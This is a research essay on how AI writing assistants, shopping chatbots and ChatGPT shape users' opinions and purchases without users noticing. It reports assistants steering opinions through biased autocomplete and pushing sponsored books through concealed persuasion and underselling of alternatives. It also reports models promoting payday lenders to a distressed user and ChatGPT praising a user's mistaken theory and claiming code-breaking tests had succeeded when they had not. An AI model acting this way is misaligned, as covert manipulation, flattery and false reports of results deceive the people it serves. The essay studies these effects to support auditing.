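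The false hints made people less likely to find the right answer and more likely to think of the misleading word, though they seldom submitted it. When they found the right answer, they were about 0.2 points less certain of it on a seven-point scale than after a true hint. A false hint may therefore lower the confidence of people who resist it, while people who follow a hint may feel that the answer came to them unprompted.

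Ammalainen and Moroshkina hid every hint because they expected that people who knew about them would attribute the ease of solving to the hints and so feel less insight. This would fit the theory that ease produces an aha moment only when a person does not know where the ease came from. If the theory is right, users should feel more insight from a chatbot's hints when they do not recognise them as hints.

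### Ideas without a right answer

Anagrams have correct answers, but people can reasonably disagree about what matters most in a street plan. McGuinness and colleagues found that the feeling of insight is a much poorer guide to quality when a problem has no single right answer. They asked the same 100 people to think of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and to rate each idea for insight and creativity. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing the participants' ratings.

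For each additional point of insight they felt, participants rated their own ideas 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges rated those ideas only 0.08 points more creative. Differences in insight accounted for about 35% of the variation in whether a person's answers to the word puzzles were right, but only 3% of the variation in how creative the judges found that person's ideas.

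The researchers also reanalysed two weeks of diaries from 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who rated their best idea each day and rated the same ideas again six months later. The writers' ratings of their aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of their other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33. Regression to the mean would narrow this gap somewhat, but the gap shrank much less among the physicists, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that this is because physicists can more often check an idea against a known standard, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and training. Both ratings came from the person who had the idea, so the decline shows that the writers changed their minds but doesn't show that their first judgement was wrong.

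These experiments used puzzles, short claims and people's ideas at work, and none involved a conversation with an AI. Unlike a swinging cord or a list of words, a chatbot can adapt its hints to what a user has just said and then praise the answer, which could strengthen the effect. But a user who becomes suspicious can also ask the chatbot what it is leading up to, which could weaken the effect.

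If the resident is like the writers, she might value the point about deliveries less after six months, when the excitement has faded. But waiting would not help her find out where the point came from, because she would be even less likely to remember what the chatbot had said.

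## Autocomplete suggestions that shift the writer's opinion

None of the puzzle experiments used an AI, but email programs and word processors now offer hints at a similar moment, when a writer pauses to think. They suggest the rest of the sentence in grey text, which the writer can accept with the tab key or ignore. If the resident wrote to her council about the street plan and stopped after "I am worried that", the software might suggest "the shops will not get their deliveries". When suggestions favour one side, writers' opinions move towards that side, apparently even among people who accept none of the text. Most writers say the assistant didn't influence them, but this is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it seems.

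### An assistant with an opinion on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For 508 people, hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other 491, why it is bad. The researchers inserted the instruction again just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to produce text that agreed with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view.

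The researchers then had 500 judges label each sentence of the posts. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of its sentences and bad in 38%. Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the difference. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the fastest writers' posts by 0.38, but still shifted those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about one in four participants accepted no suggestions.

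In a later survey, participants answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The positive assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, which means that much of the slant in what people wrote did not carry over into their stated opinions.

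An auditor could not reliably tell from the survey answers alone who had used the assistant. In a sample drawn equally from the control group and the positive group, an auditor who assumed that everyone who answered "good" had used the assistant would be right 56% of the time.

The researchers also asked participants at the end what they had thought before the discussion. Because the groups were random, their earlier opinions should have been about the same. But the assistant shifted the opinions participants recalled too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions. It may also mean that some participants misremembered their old opinion as closer to the new one, as the students in the busing experiment did.

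### Five more topics

Jakesch and colleagues had tested a single topic, which they chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested more political questions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote alone, and a second group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing, among questions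 on unrelated topics that disguised the study's purpose.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who didn't. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the 14 points that Swedish voters moved after seeing a false political profile. People who read the list of arguments moved less than those who saw the autocomplete suggestions.

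The second experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 participants, who each wrote about one of four topics. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. When one participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view," the assistant suggested saying that it should be illegal because it "violates the Eighth Amendment".

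The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the position its suggestions favored, while the control group did not. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. A general tendency of AI to push people to the left or right can't explain it either, because the suggestions leaned left on two topics and right on the other two. The researchers' only follow-up came soon after the writing, so it is unknown whether the shift lasts for weeks.

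### People who accepted none of the text

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Science News reports a shift of almost half a point for everyone who saw the suggestions, so the shift may have been smaller among those who accepted none.

These people chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. The most likely difference would make the result more convincing. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, this group would have included many opponents of testing and, without any influence, would have rated testing lower than the control group did. The result would be less convincing if people ignored the suggestions because they already had plenty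 to say in favour of testing. The second experiment offers a better check, because the researchers could compare people's answers with their earlier ones. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that opinions shifted across all the topics, including among people who used none of the AI's text.

This could happen when people read a suggestion, reject it and then write about the same subject in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session, and the researchers estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 of those 110 seconds evaluating them.

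Bhat and colleagues also used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. If a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text the participant wrote themselves were 1.65 times as high.

That second figure may overstate the influence, because the suggestions continued what people had already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. But their posts included text they accepted from the AI. Comparing only the self-written text of the assisted groups with the control group's posts, topic by topic,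 would be a better test.

The researchers also interviewed 19 new participants, who watched a replay of their own session straight after writing. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Two people disagreed with the suggestions and wanted to argue against them, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about. But arguing back would presumably move a person's opinion away from the AI's side, so it can't account for the average shift.

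These writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But the writers did not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. If the resident deletes the grey text about deliveries and writes her own sentence about vans, a count of accepted words will not include the assistant's contribution. To find it, an auditor would need a record of what appeared on her screen.

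### Warnings before and after writing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that people would resist the suggestions if they knew about the bias. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before writing and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in opinion.

Accounts differ on what the warning said. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a writer can't tell from a general notice which way to correct her opinion.

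The experiment was probably large enough to show that the warning did not remove most of the influence, but a modest benefit would have been harder to detect. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly into control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.25 points (both assumptions), a comparison of the warned and unwarned groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, or a somewhat smaller one if it adjusted for people's earlier answers. A warning that cut a half-point shift by a third, or about 0.17 points, could easily have gone undetected.

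Even after a clear warning, it is difficult for the writer to correct for the assistant's influence. She has to estimate what she would have thought without it, and by then some of the reasons she can think of may have come from the assistant. A debriefing comes even later, after she has written the essay. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine."

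### Why the opinions shift

People can persuade themselves by arguing for a position. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with students in 39 laboratories. Some students wrote an essay in favour of a rise in tuition fees, which they opposed, and others wrote about a neutral topic. Those who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them.

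The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. It predicts a larger change in people who choose to write the essay than in people who are told to, because the latter can blame the instruction. The replication found no such difference. Writing did change opinions, but perhaps only because it made students think of arguments for higher fees, which writing the neutral essay did not do.

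The same uncertainty applies to writing assistants. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete moved opinions more than a list of arguments did. In their preprint's abstract, they attributed part of the influence to people putting biased views into their own writing. In the published abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, they said only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect.

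Autocomplete may simply have presented arguments more effectively than the list did, whether or not people wrote them down. This more cautious explanation is easier to defend. People who read the list saw the arguments once, before they started writing. Autocomplete offered arguments repeatedly, when the writer was looking for something to say, and fitted them to the sentence she had begun. This explanation also most easily accounts for the shift among people who accepted no suggestions.

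Jakesch and colleagues doubted that arguments were the whole explanation. They reasoned that people convinced by arguments would change gradually, but the assistant affected participants' posts from the first sentence and its effect did not grow. However, this pattern describes what people wrote, and a writer can accept a biased first sentence before it has convinced her of anything. The survey measured opinions only at the end, so participants' opinions could have changed gradually before then.

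Another possibility is that people work out what they think partly from what they have written, as self-perception theory proposes. A person with no firm view on fracking who has just written four sentences in favour of it may conclude that she supports it. Similarly, people in choice-blindness experiments took a false record of their answers as evidence of their own opinions. The effect of self-perception should be strongest in people with weak opinions and absent in people whose essays show no slant.

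People who accepted no suggestions are therefore a good test of this theory, but only if someone checks what they wrote. If their essays leaned towards the AI's side, they could have inferred their opinions from their own sentences, or persuaded themselves by composing them. If their essays did not, but their opinions still shifted, reading the suggestions must have been enough to shift them. The data from the 2023 experiment are public and include the judges' labels, so researchers could check this for the quarter of participants who accepted no suggestions.

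A new experiment could separate the effects of reading and writing more directly. One person would write with a biased assistant, and a second would watch a recording of the session. If the viewer's opinion moved as far as the writer's, writing would not be needed to explain the shift.

Suggestions can also change later decisions about a person. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluated a job candidate named either Jennifer or John in writing, then proposed a salary. When the AI's suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth, people offered Jennifer significantly less than John. When the suggestions emphasised analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The researchers attribute the change to the words evaluators used, but the evaluators also read those words, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect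 of writing them from the effect of reading them either.

Finally, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The researchers also argue that people who did not notice the bias could not have been adjusting their answers to match it. That argument depends on self-reports, and someone eager to please might also describe the assistant as balanced.

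The 2026 results are better evidence against this explanation. People who read the list of arguments could have guessed the answer the researchers wanted just as easily, but their opinions shifted less. Participants who were warned about bias had reason to think they were supposed to resist it, but their opinions shifted anyway. However, people may still have wanted to appear consistent with the essay they had just submitted. Asking for their opinions several weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, would reduce that pressure.

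### What a denial of influence can show

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with two statements: "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument." The table groups their answers by whether the assistant's position matched the participant's own.

| | Assistant agreed with them | Assistant disagreed with them |
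|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had affected their argument | 34% | About 20% |

Participants gave similar answers in 2026. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

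The answers about balance are fairly good evidence that people missed the bias, because the researchers had built it in. The evidence is imperfect because a person can find one-sided suggestions reasonable, and because some of the suggestions weren't one-sided. Judges found that the 2023 assistant took the intended side 86% of the time when it wrote a whole sentence, but only 62% of the time when it completed a sentence the writer had begun.

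Participants' answers about whether the assistant influenced them are much harder to interpret. A denial is mistaken only if the assistant did influence that participant, and no one knows what any one participant would have thought without it.

An average shift of just under half a point can leave most people's answers unchanged. Suppose that participants in 2026 could choose only whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that nobody moved away from the AI's side. Everyone who changed their answer then moved by at least one point, so fewer than half can have changed it. Even if everyone had perfect insight into their own opinions, most would truthfully say that the assistant had not changed their answer.

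The real number of people influenced could be higher, because some may have moved away from the AI's side, and others may have become more or less sure without changing the number they chose. We can't tell how many from the averages. Similarly, in 2023, the positive assistant could have raised the share answering "good" from 35% to 45% by changing the answers of 10 people in 100. More than 10 in 100 reported an effect, although they may have meant an effect on what they wrote.

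Asking for opinions in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, does not show whether the suggestions changed a particular person's opinion. Someone whose rating rises from 3 to 4 over several weeks may have read a newspaper article, or may have ticked a different box without changing their mind. The control group's average did not change, but individual ratings in it could have moved in both directions.

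People may also answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied surveys that ask whether a piece of information made people more or less likely to support a politician. They found that people often answer with how much they support the politician now. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

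In one of Graham and Coppock's experiments, people read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But when the researchers compared people who had read the accusation with people who had not, they found the opposite pattern. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably supported him little to begin with.

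In the 2023 answers, people who agreed with the assistant were more likely to say that it had affected their argument, although they had less room to move towards its position. Some of them may similarly have been expressing approval of its suggestions. But they also accepted more of its text, so the assistant may have changed their posts more.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion and then what it would have been without the information. For Cornish, this gave estimated drops of about 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.5 among Democrats. These estimates were still wrong, but the effect was in fact larger among Republicans. Researchers could ask users of a writing assistant what they would have answered if they had written alone, and compare the average guess with the control group's answers. They would also need to ask users of an even-handed assistant the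 same question, to count false alarms.

Researchers can also check the denials as a group if they record opinions in advance. If people who denied being influenced moved towards the AI's side on average, and the control group did not, many of those denials were probably wrong. If people who admitted being influenced moved no further than those who denied it, neither answer would help an auditor tell whose minds the assistant had changed.

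## A shopping assistant that hides its sales purpose

People's stated opinions can shift for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how a writing assistant affected any one person. A purchase is easier to interpret when the product the assistant promotes is chosen at random. In January and February 2026, researchers at Princeton University used software to randomly select books for AI shopping assistants to sell. When the researchers told the assistants to push those books hard, the share of shoppers who chose one more than doubled, and most shoppers said they had noticed no bias.

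Companies already sell advertising in chatbots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in ChatGPT by October 2026, and more than 1.2 billion people were using it each week. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the chatbot's answers, and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. The Princeton experiment tested an assistant that would break this policy, because it argues for the sponsor's product itself.

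### Five ways to sell the same books

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles priced between $3 and $10, and expected to receive it. If a shopper asked the assistant for novels about the Second World War, it would search the catalogue and show her five books, one of which the software had picked at random as "sponsored". Other shoppers used an ordinary search engine, where two of the ten books on each page were sponsored.

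| How people shopped | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Listed first | 22.4% |
| Neutral chat | Shown first, with no promotion | 26.8% |
| Persuading chat | Promoted strongly, with the purpose kept secret | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | Promoted strongly, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | Promoted in ways meant to avoid suspicion | 40.7% |

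People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so listing those books first made little difference. The gap between the search engine and the neutral chat could be chance, so talking to an assistant also made little difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade added 34 percentage points to the share of people who picked a sponsored book.

The assistants ran on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. In the persuading chat, their success rates ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 shoppers per model, the researchers could not establish that any model was better at selling than another.

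The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions in a second experiment, about two weeks after the first. Comparing these versions with the other three therefore assumes that the February shoppers resembled the January ones. They probably did, because the researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but random assignment does not guarantee it.

### Praise for one book and faint praise for the rest

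To find out how the assistants persuaded people, the researchers listed eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that steer shoppers away from one. Three language models checked the assistants' descriptions for these tactics, and the researchers counted a tactic as present only if all three models agreed.

In the persuading chat, the assistants used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. The gap was 65 points for linking a book to the shopper's tastes and 43 points for making favourable claims about its reception that could not be checked against the catalogue. The assistants rarely made provably false claims.

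The assistants also undersold the alternatives. They attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often, for example by warning that a book was slow, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books best predicted whether a shopper chose the sponsored one, followed by links to her tastes. Superlatives did not predict it, probably because almost every sponsored book received them. These are only correlations. The assistants chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so a shopper who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted more of them. But if underselling does matter, it would help explain why people miss the persuasion, since a shopper on guard against a hard sell would look for exaggerated praise, not dull descriptions of other books.

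In the concealed version, the researchers told the assistants to be subtle and to keep the descriptions similar in length, but descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer. The assistants linked sponsored books to the shopper's tastes about half as often as before, relative to the other books, and nearly stopped giving the others flat descriptions. Concealed persuasion was 20.5 points weaker, and differences in tactics and wording statistically account for almost all of that gap.

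### How the detection score works

After choosing, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books the assistant had recommended to them and marked the ones they thought it had favoured. Each person's score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, and those who said no scored zero.

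The average score is therefore the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by the average accuracy of those people. For the persuading chat, this gives

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

or 17.9%. The table shows both parts for all five groups. The products do not always match the scores exactly, because the researchers adjusted each figure separately to give the five models equal weight.

| | Noticed bias | Share of marked books that were sponsored | Detection score |
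|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Shoppers who suspected any bias usually knew which books the assistant was pushing. The persuading chat's score was only 17.9%, below the 20% chance of picking out a sponsored book by random guessing, because most shoppers reported no bias. They account for 77.7 of the 82.1 points by which the score fell short of perfect. Not noticing accounts for a similar share of the shortfall in the other two persuasion groups.

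The score also ignores sponsored books that people failed to mark. Someone who saw three sponsored books and marked only one of them would still score 100%.

Some shoppers in the neutral chat reported bias although nobody was trying to persuade them, and not all of them were mistaken, since the chat did show sponsored books first. If equal numbers of shoppers had used the neutral and persuading chats, 68% of those who reported bias would have come from the persuading chat. For concealed persuasion the figure would be 58%, and the difference between the neutral and concealed-persuasion groups' answers could be due to chance. An auditor would therefore learn very little from the yes-or-no answers about whether an assistant had used concealed persuasion, and would learn more from the books shoppers marked.

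An earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), found much higher awareness. In it, 528 people in Britain discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with an assistant that secretly favoured one of them, chosen at random. About 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those identified the right novel. However, participants were told in advance that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they were offered a £2 bonus for correct answers. Every assistant favoured a book, so "yes" was always the correct answer, and participants could give it just by remembering the instructions. Their success in naming the right novel is better evidence, because guesses would have been right only half the time.

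Reversing the direction of the steering changed the share of participants who chose a given novel by about 36 percentage points. The effect was still clear among people who had noticed the steering.

### Influence that nobody reported

The Princeton researchers conclude that the assistants influenced many more people than noticed. The averages show this for the persuading chat, where 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% in the neutral chat. The persuasion must therefore have changed the choice of at least 34% of shoppers. Only 22% noticed bias, so at least 12% were swayed without reporting bias.

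The same subtraction does not work for concealed persuasion. Many of the 40.7% who chose a sponsored book would have done so anyway, and we can be sure only that the persuasion changed the choice of at least about 14% of shoppers. Since 14.6% noticed bias, the averages do not rule out that every influenced shopper noticed it. But this is very unlikely, because almost as many people reported bias in the neutral chat.

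Concealment also lost the seller many sales. For every 100 shoppers, the persuading chat sold about 34 more sponsored books than the neutral chat, and about 12 more people noticed bias. The concealed version sold about 14 more than the neutral chat, and about 4 more people noticed. Both gained roughly three sales for each additional person who noticed, although the second ratio is very uncertain. A seller interested only in sales would therefore have little reason to conceal the persuasion further. Concealment would make more sense for a company worried about complaints or a regulator.

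### The "Sponsored" label

In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of those products. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the persuading chat, but this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment makes it unlikely that this kind of label removes most of the effect of persuasion, but it does not show that labels are useless. The plausible range runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and a 15-point reduction would have removed nearly half of the effect.

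The researchers also report that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted products despite the labels. Their method does not quite support this, because it first asked whether participants had noticed any bias. A shopper who saw the label and considered it ordinary, honest advertising could reasonably answer no, and would then not be asked which books the assistant favoured. Asking everyone which books had carried a label would have shown who had missed it.

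The label told shoppers that a book was sponsored, but not that the assistant was underselling the other four because of the sponsorship. Some assistants presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Fuller disclosures have reduced persuasion in other settings. Live notes on manipulative tactics did so in Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, and so did a statement of persuasive intent before chats about policy in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

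It may also matter whether the label applies to a product or to the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. These users have some reason to expect a sales pitch from the start. The Princeton shoppers were using what looked like a general assistant, which recommended sponsored and unsponsored books side by side.

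### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

To test whether the assistants had talked people into books they did not want, the researchers let participants swap the book they had chosen for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again.

Before the reveal, 37.6% of people in the persuading chat kept their book, compared with 30.3% in the neutral chat and 33.1% with the search engine. The labelled and concealed groups were similar to the persuading one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People in all five groups were about equally confident that the book was a good fit for them. An auditor therefore could not have judged from shoppers' satisfaction whether an assistant had steered them.

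After the reveal, the share who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the persuading chat, 5.0 with labels and 5.2 with concealment. The researchers interpret these small drops as a sign of genuine conviction. Of the roughly 152 people in the persuading chat who had kept their book, 26 switched to the dollar, so about five in six stood by their decision.

Some of those 152 people had chosen unsponsored books, and the reveal gave them less reason to reconsider. If people kept both kinds of book equally often, about 93 of the 152 had a sponsored one. Even if all 26 who changed their minds came from that group, more than 70% of the group kept their book.

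The share who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, so the drop does not measure regret about persuasion alone. The extra 2 points in the persuading chat could be due to chance. Some people may have disliked learning that the shop had sponsors, or that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

The test is also weak evidence of whether people endorsed the preference the assistant had given them. They could exchange their book for a dollar, but not for one of the other four books. A shopper may think a sponsored novel is worth more than a dollar and still have preferred another one if the assistant had described it fairly. She can't easily judge this, because most of what she knows about the other four came from an assistant that undersold them. A better test would give her fair descriptions of all five books after the reveal and let her swap.

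People can also keep a product and still object to how it was sold to them, as a Princeton shopper who kept her novel might have. In *GenAI Advertising* by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot that showed either no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads woven into its answers. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but found the practice manipulative and intrusive once they learned of it.

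The stakes were low. Participants did not spend their own money, and most preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The researchers had also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a car or choosing a pension has more reason to check what an assistant says, and probably has firmer preferences. On the other hand, the assistants had to promote whichever book the software picked. A real advertiser could choose shoppers who were already likely to want its product, which might make persuasion easier.

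### An auditor's test that shoppers cannot run

A shopper sees only one conversation, so if the assistant is warm about one war novel and cool about four others, she can't tell whether it favors that novel because it suits her or because it is sponsored. The researchers could tell whether sponsorship mattered by comparing many conversations, because sponsorship was assigned to books at random. An assistant that ignored sponsorship would lead about one shopper in five to a sponsored book, whatever their tastes, or slightly more if it showed sponsored books first. An auditor of conversations about the street plan would have to decide what a fair description of the plan contains, but the researchers did not have to decide this for each book.

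The test would need only about 15 shoppers for an 80% chance of detecting the persuading assistant, and about 85 for the concealed one, if the auditor used the neutral chat's 26.8% as the benchmark. The auditor still could not tell which purchases the assistant had caused.

In an ordinary shop, businesses pay to reach people who are likely to want their products, so even a fair assistant might recommend sponsored products more often than others. The company that runs the assistant could control for this by randomly assigning sponsors in a small share of conversations. An outside auditor could do the same only by controlling the assistant's instructions.

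Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, ran such a test on twelve language models without human shoppers. They told each model that it worked for a travel site with three randomly chosen airline sponsors, then asked it for help with a flight. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the figure fell to 1.0%.

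A shopper can make that request without suspecting anything. The request probably works so well because a table puts the two prices side by side, so it might help less with two novels that cost the same. Maier and colleagues also show how easily an automated audit can go wrong. In their first attempt, the model that classified the answers ran out of space before giving its classifications, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when earlier results implied about 65%.

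The same tests included a more serious case, in which a user said they were in financial distress and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 96% of trials, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so every time. These results show that models will promote harmful products, but they don't measure how many people would take out a loan.

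### Noticing bias and claiming the choice

The Princeton experiment measured whether people noticed steering, not whether they thought the choice, or the reasons for it, had been their own idea. A shopper who misses the bias may still remember that the assistant recommended the book.

The researchers asked whether participants had felt in control of the shopping process, which was the closest they came to measuring whether participants felt their choices were their own. They reported the answers only as part of an average satisfaction score, which was almost the same in the persuading and neutral chats (4.16 and 4.19 out of 5). The writers who used a biased autocomplete also felt in control, because they could reject its suggestions.

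Shoppers may be most likely to mistake the assistant's reasons for their own when it links a book to their tastes. Suppose a shopper mentions that she likes family stories, and the assistant replies that the sponsored war novel is really about a family. Because the assistant based its argument on something she said, she might remember a week later that she wanted a family story and found one. Researchers could test this by asking buyers from both the persuading and neutral chats whether they or the assistant first mentioned their reason for choosing the book, then checking the answers against the transcripts.

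## Chatbots that confirm mistaken discoveries

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told ChatGPT to convince Brooks of anything, whereas the Princeton shopping assistants had instructions to sell particular books. The belief grew out of a remark Brooks made, which the chatbot praised, extended and then claimed to have tested.

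Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed Brooks's chats with ChatGPT in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), which DT Next reprinted. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT replied with more than a million.

### Who proposed what

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes some of the passages that show where the ideas came from. Brooks had asked about pi after watching a video with his son. ChatGPT told him that nobody knows whether nature follows mathematics or mathematics is just a tool for describing nature, and he replied that it seemed "like a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and explained that mathematics tends to deal with perfect, flat shapes, whereas the universe has three dimensions plus time. Brooks then suggested that numbers themselves might change over time.

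ChatGPT supplied most of the rest. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and proposed trying it on the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable load into a limited space. When Brooks asked about other uses for the theory, it suggested cryptography. It wrote programs that he did not understand, and when these made little progress in breaking real codes, it reported successes that had not happened. Then it told him, "You just showed it can be broken." Tuor would call this attribution laundering, because ChatGPT chose the problem, wrote the programs and made up the result, then gave Brooks the credit.

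Brooks told Hill and Freedman that he and the chatbot had developed a framework "based on my ideas". As far as the published excerpts show, he was right. He had suggested that numbers might change, and he knew that ChatGPT was doing much of the work. But he was mistaken about the idea's value and about whether the tests were real. A log of who said what first would have supported his account without correcting those mistakes.

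Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, which at first told him that if the theory worked, his mind would be almost unprecedented in human history. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini answered that the chance of it being real was close to zero, and within about half an hour he had stopped believing in his theory.

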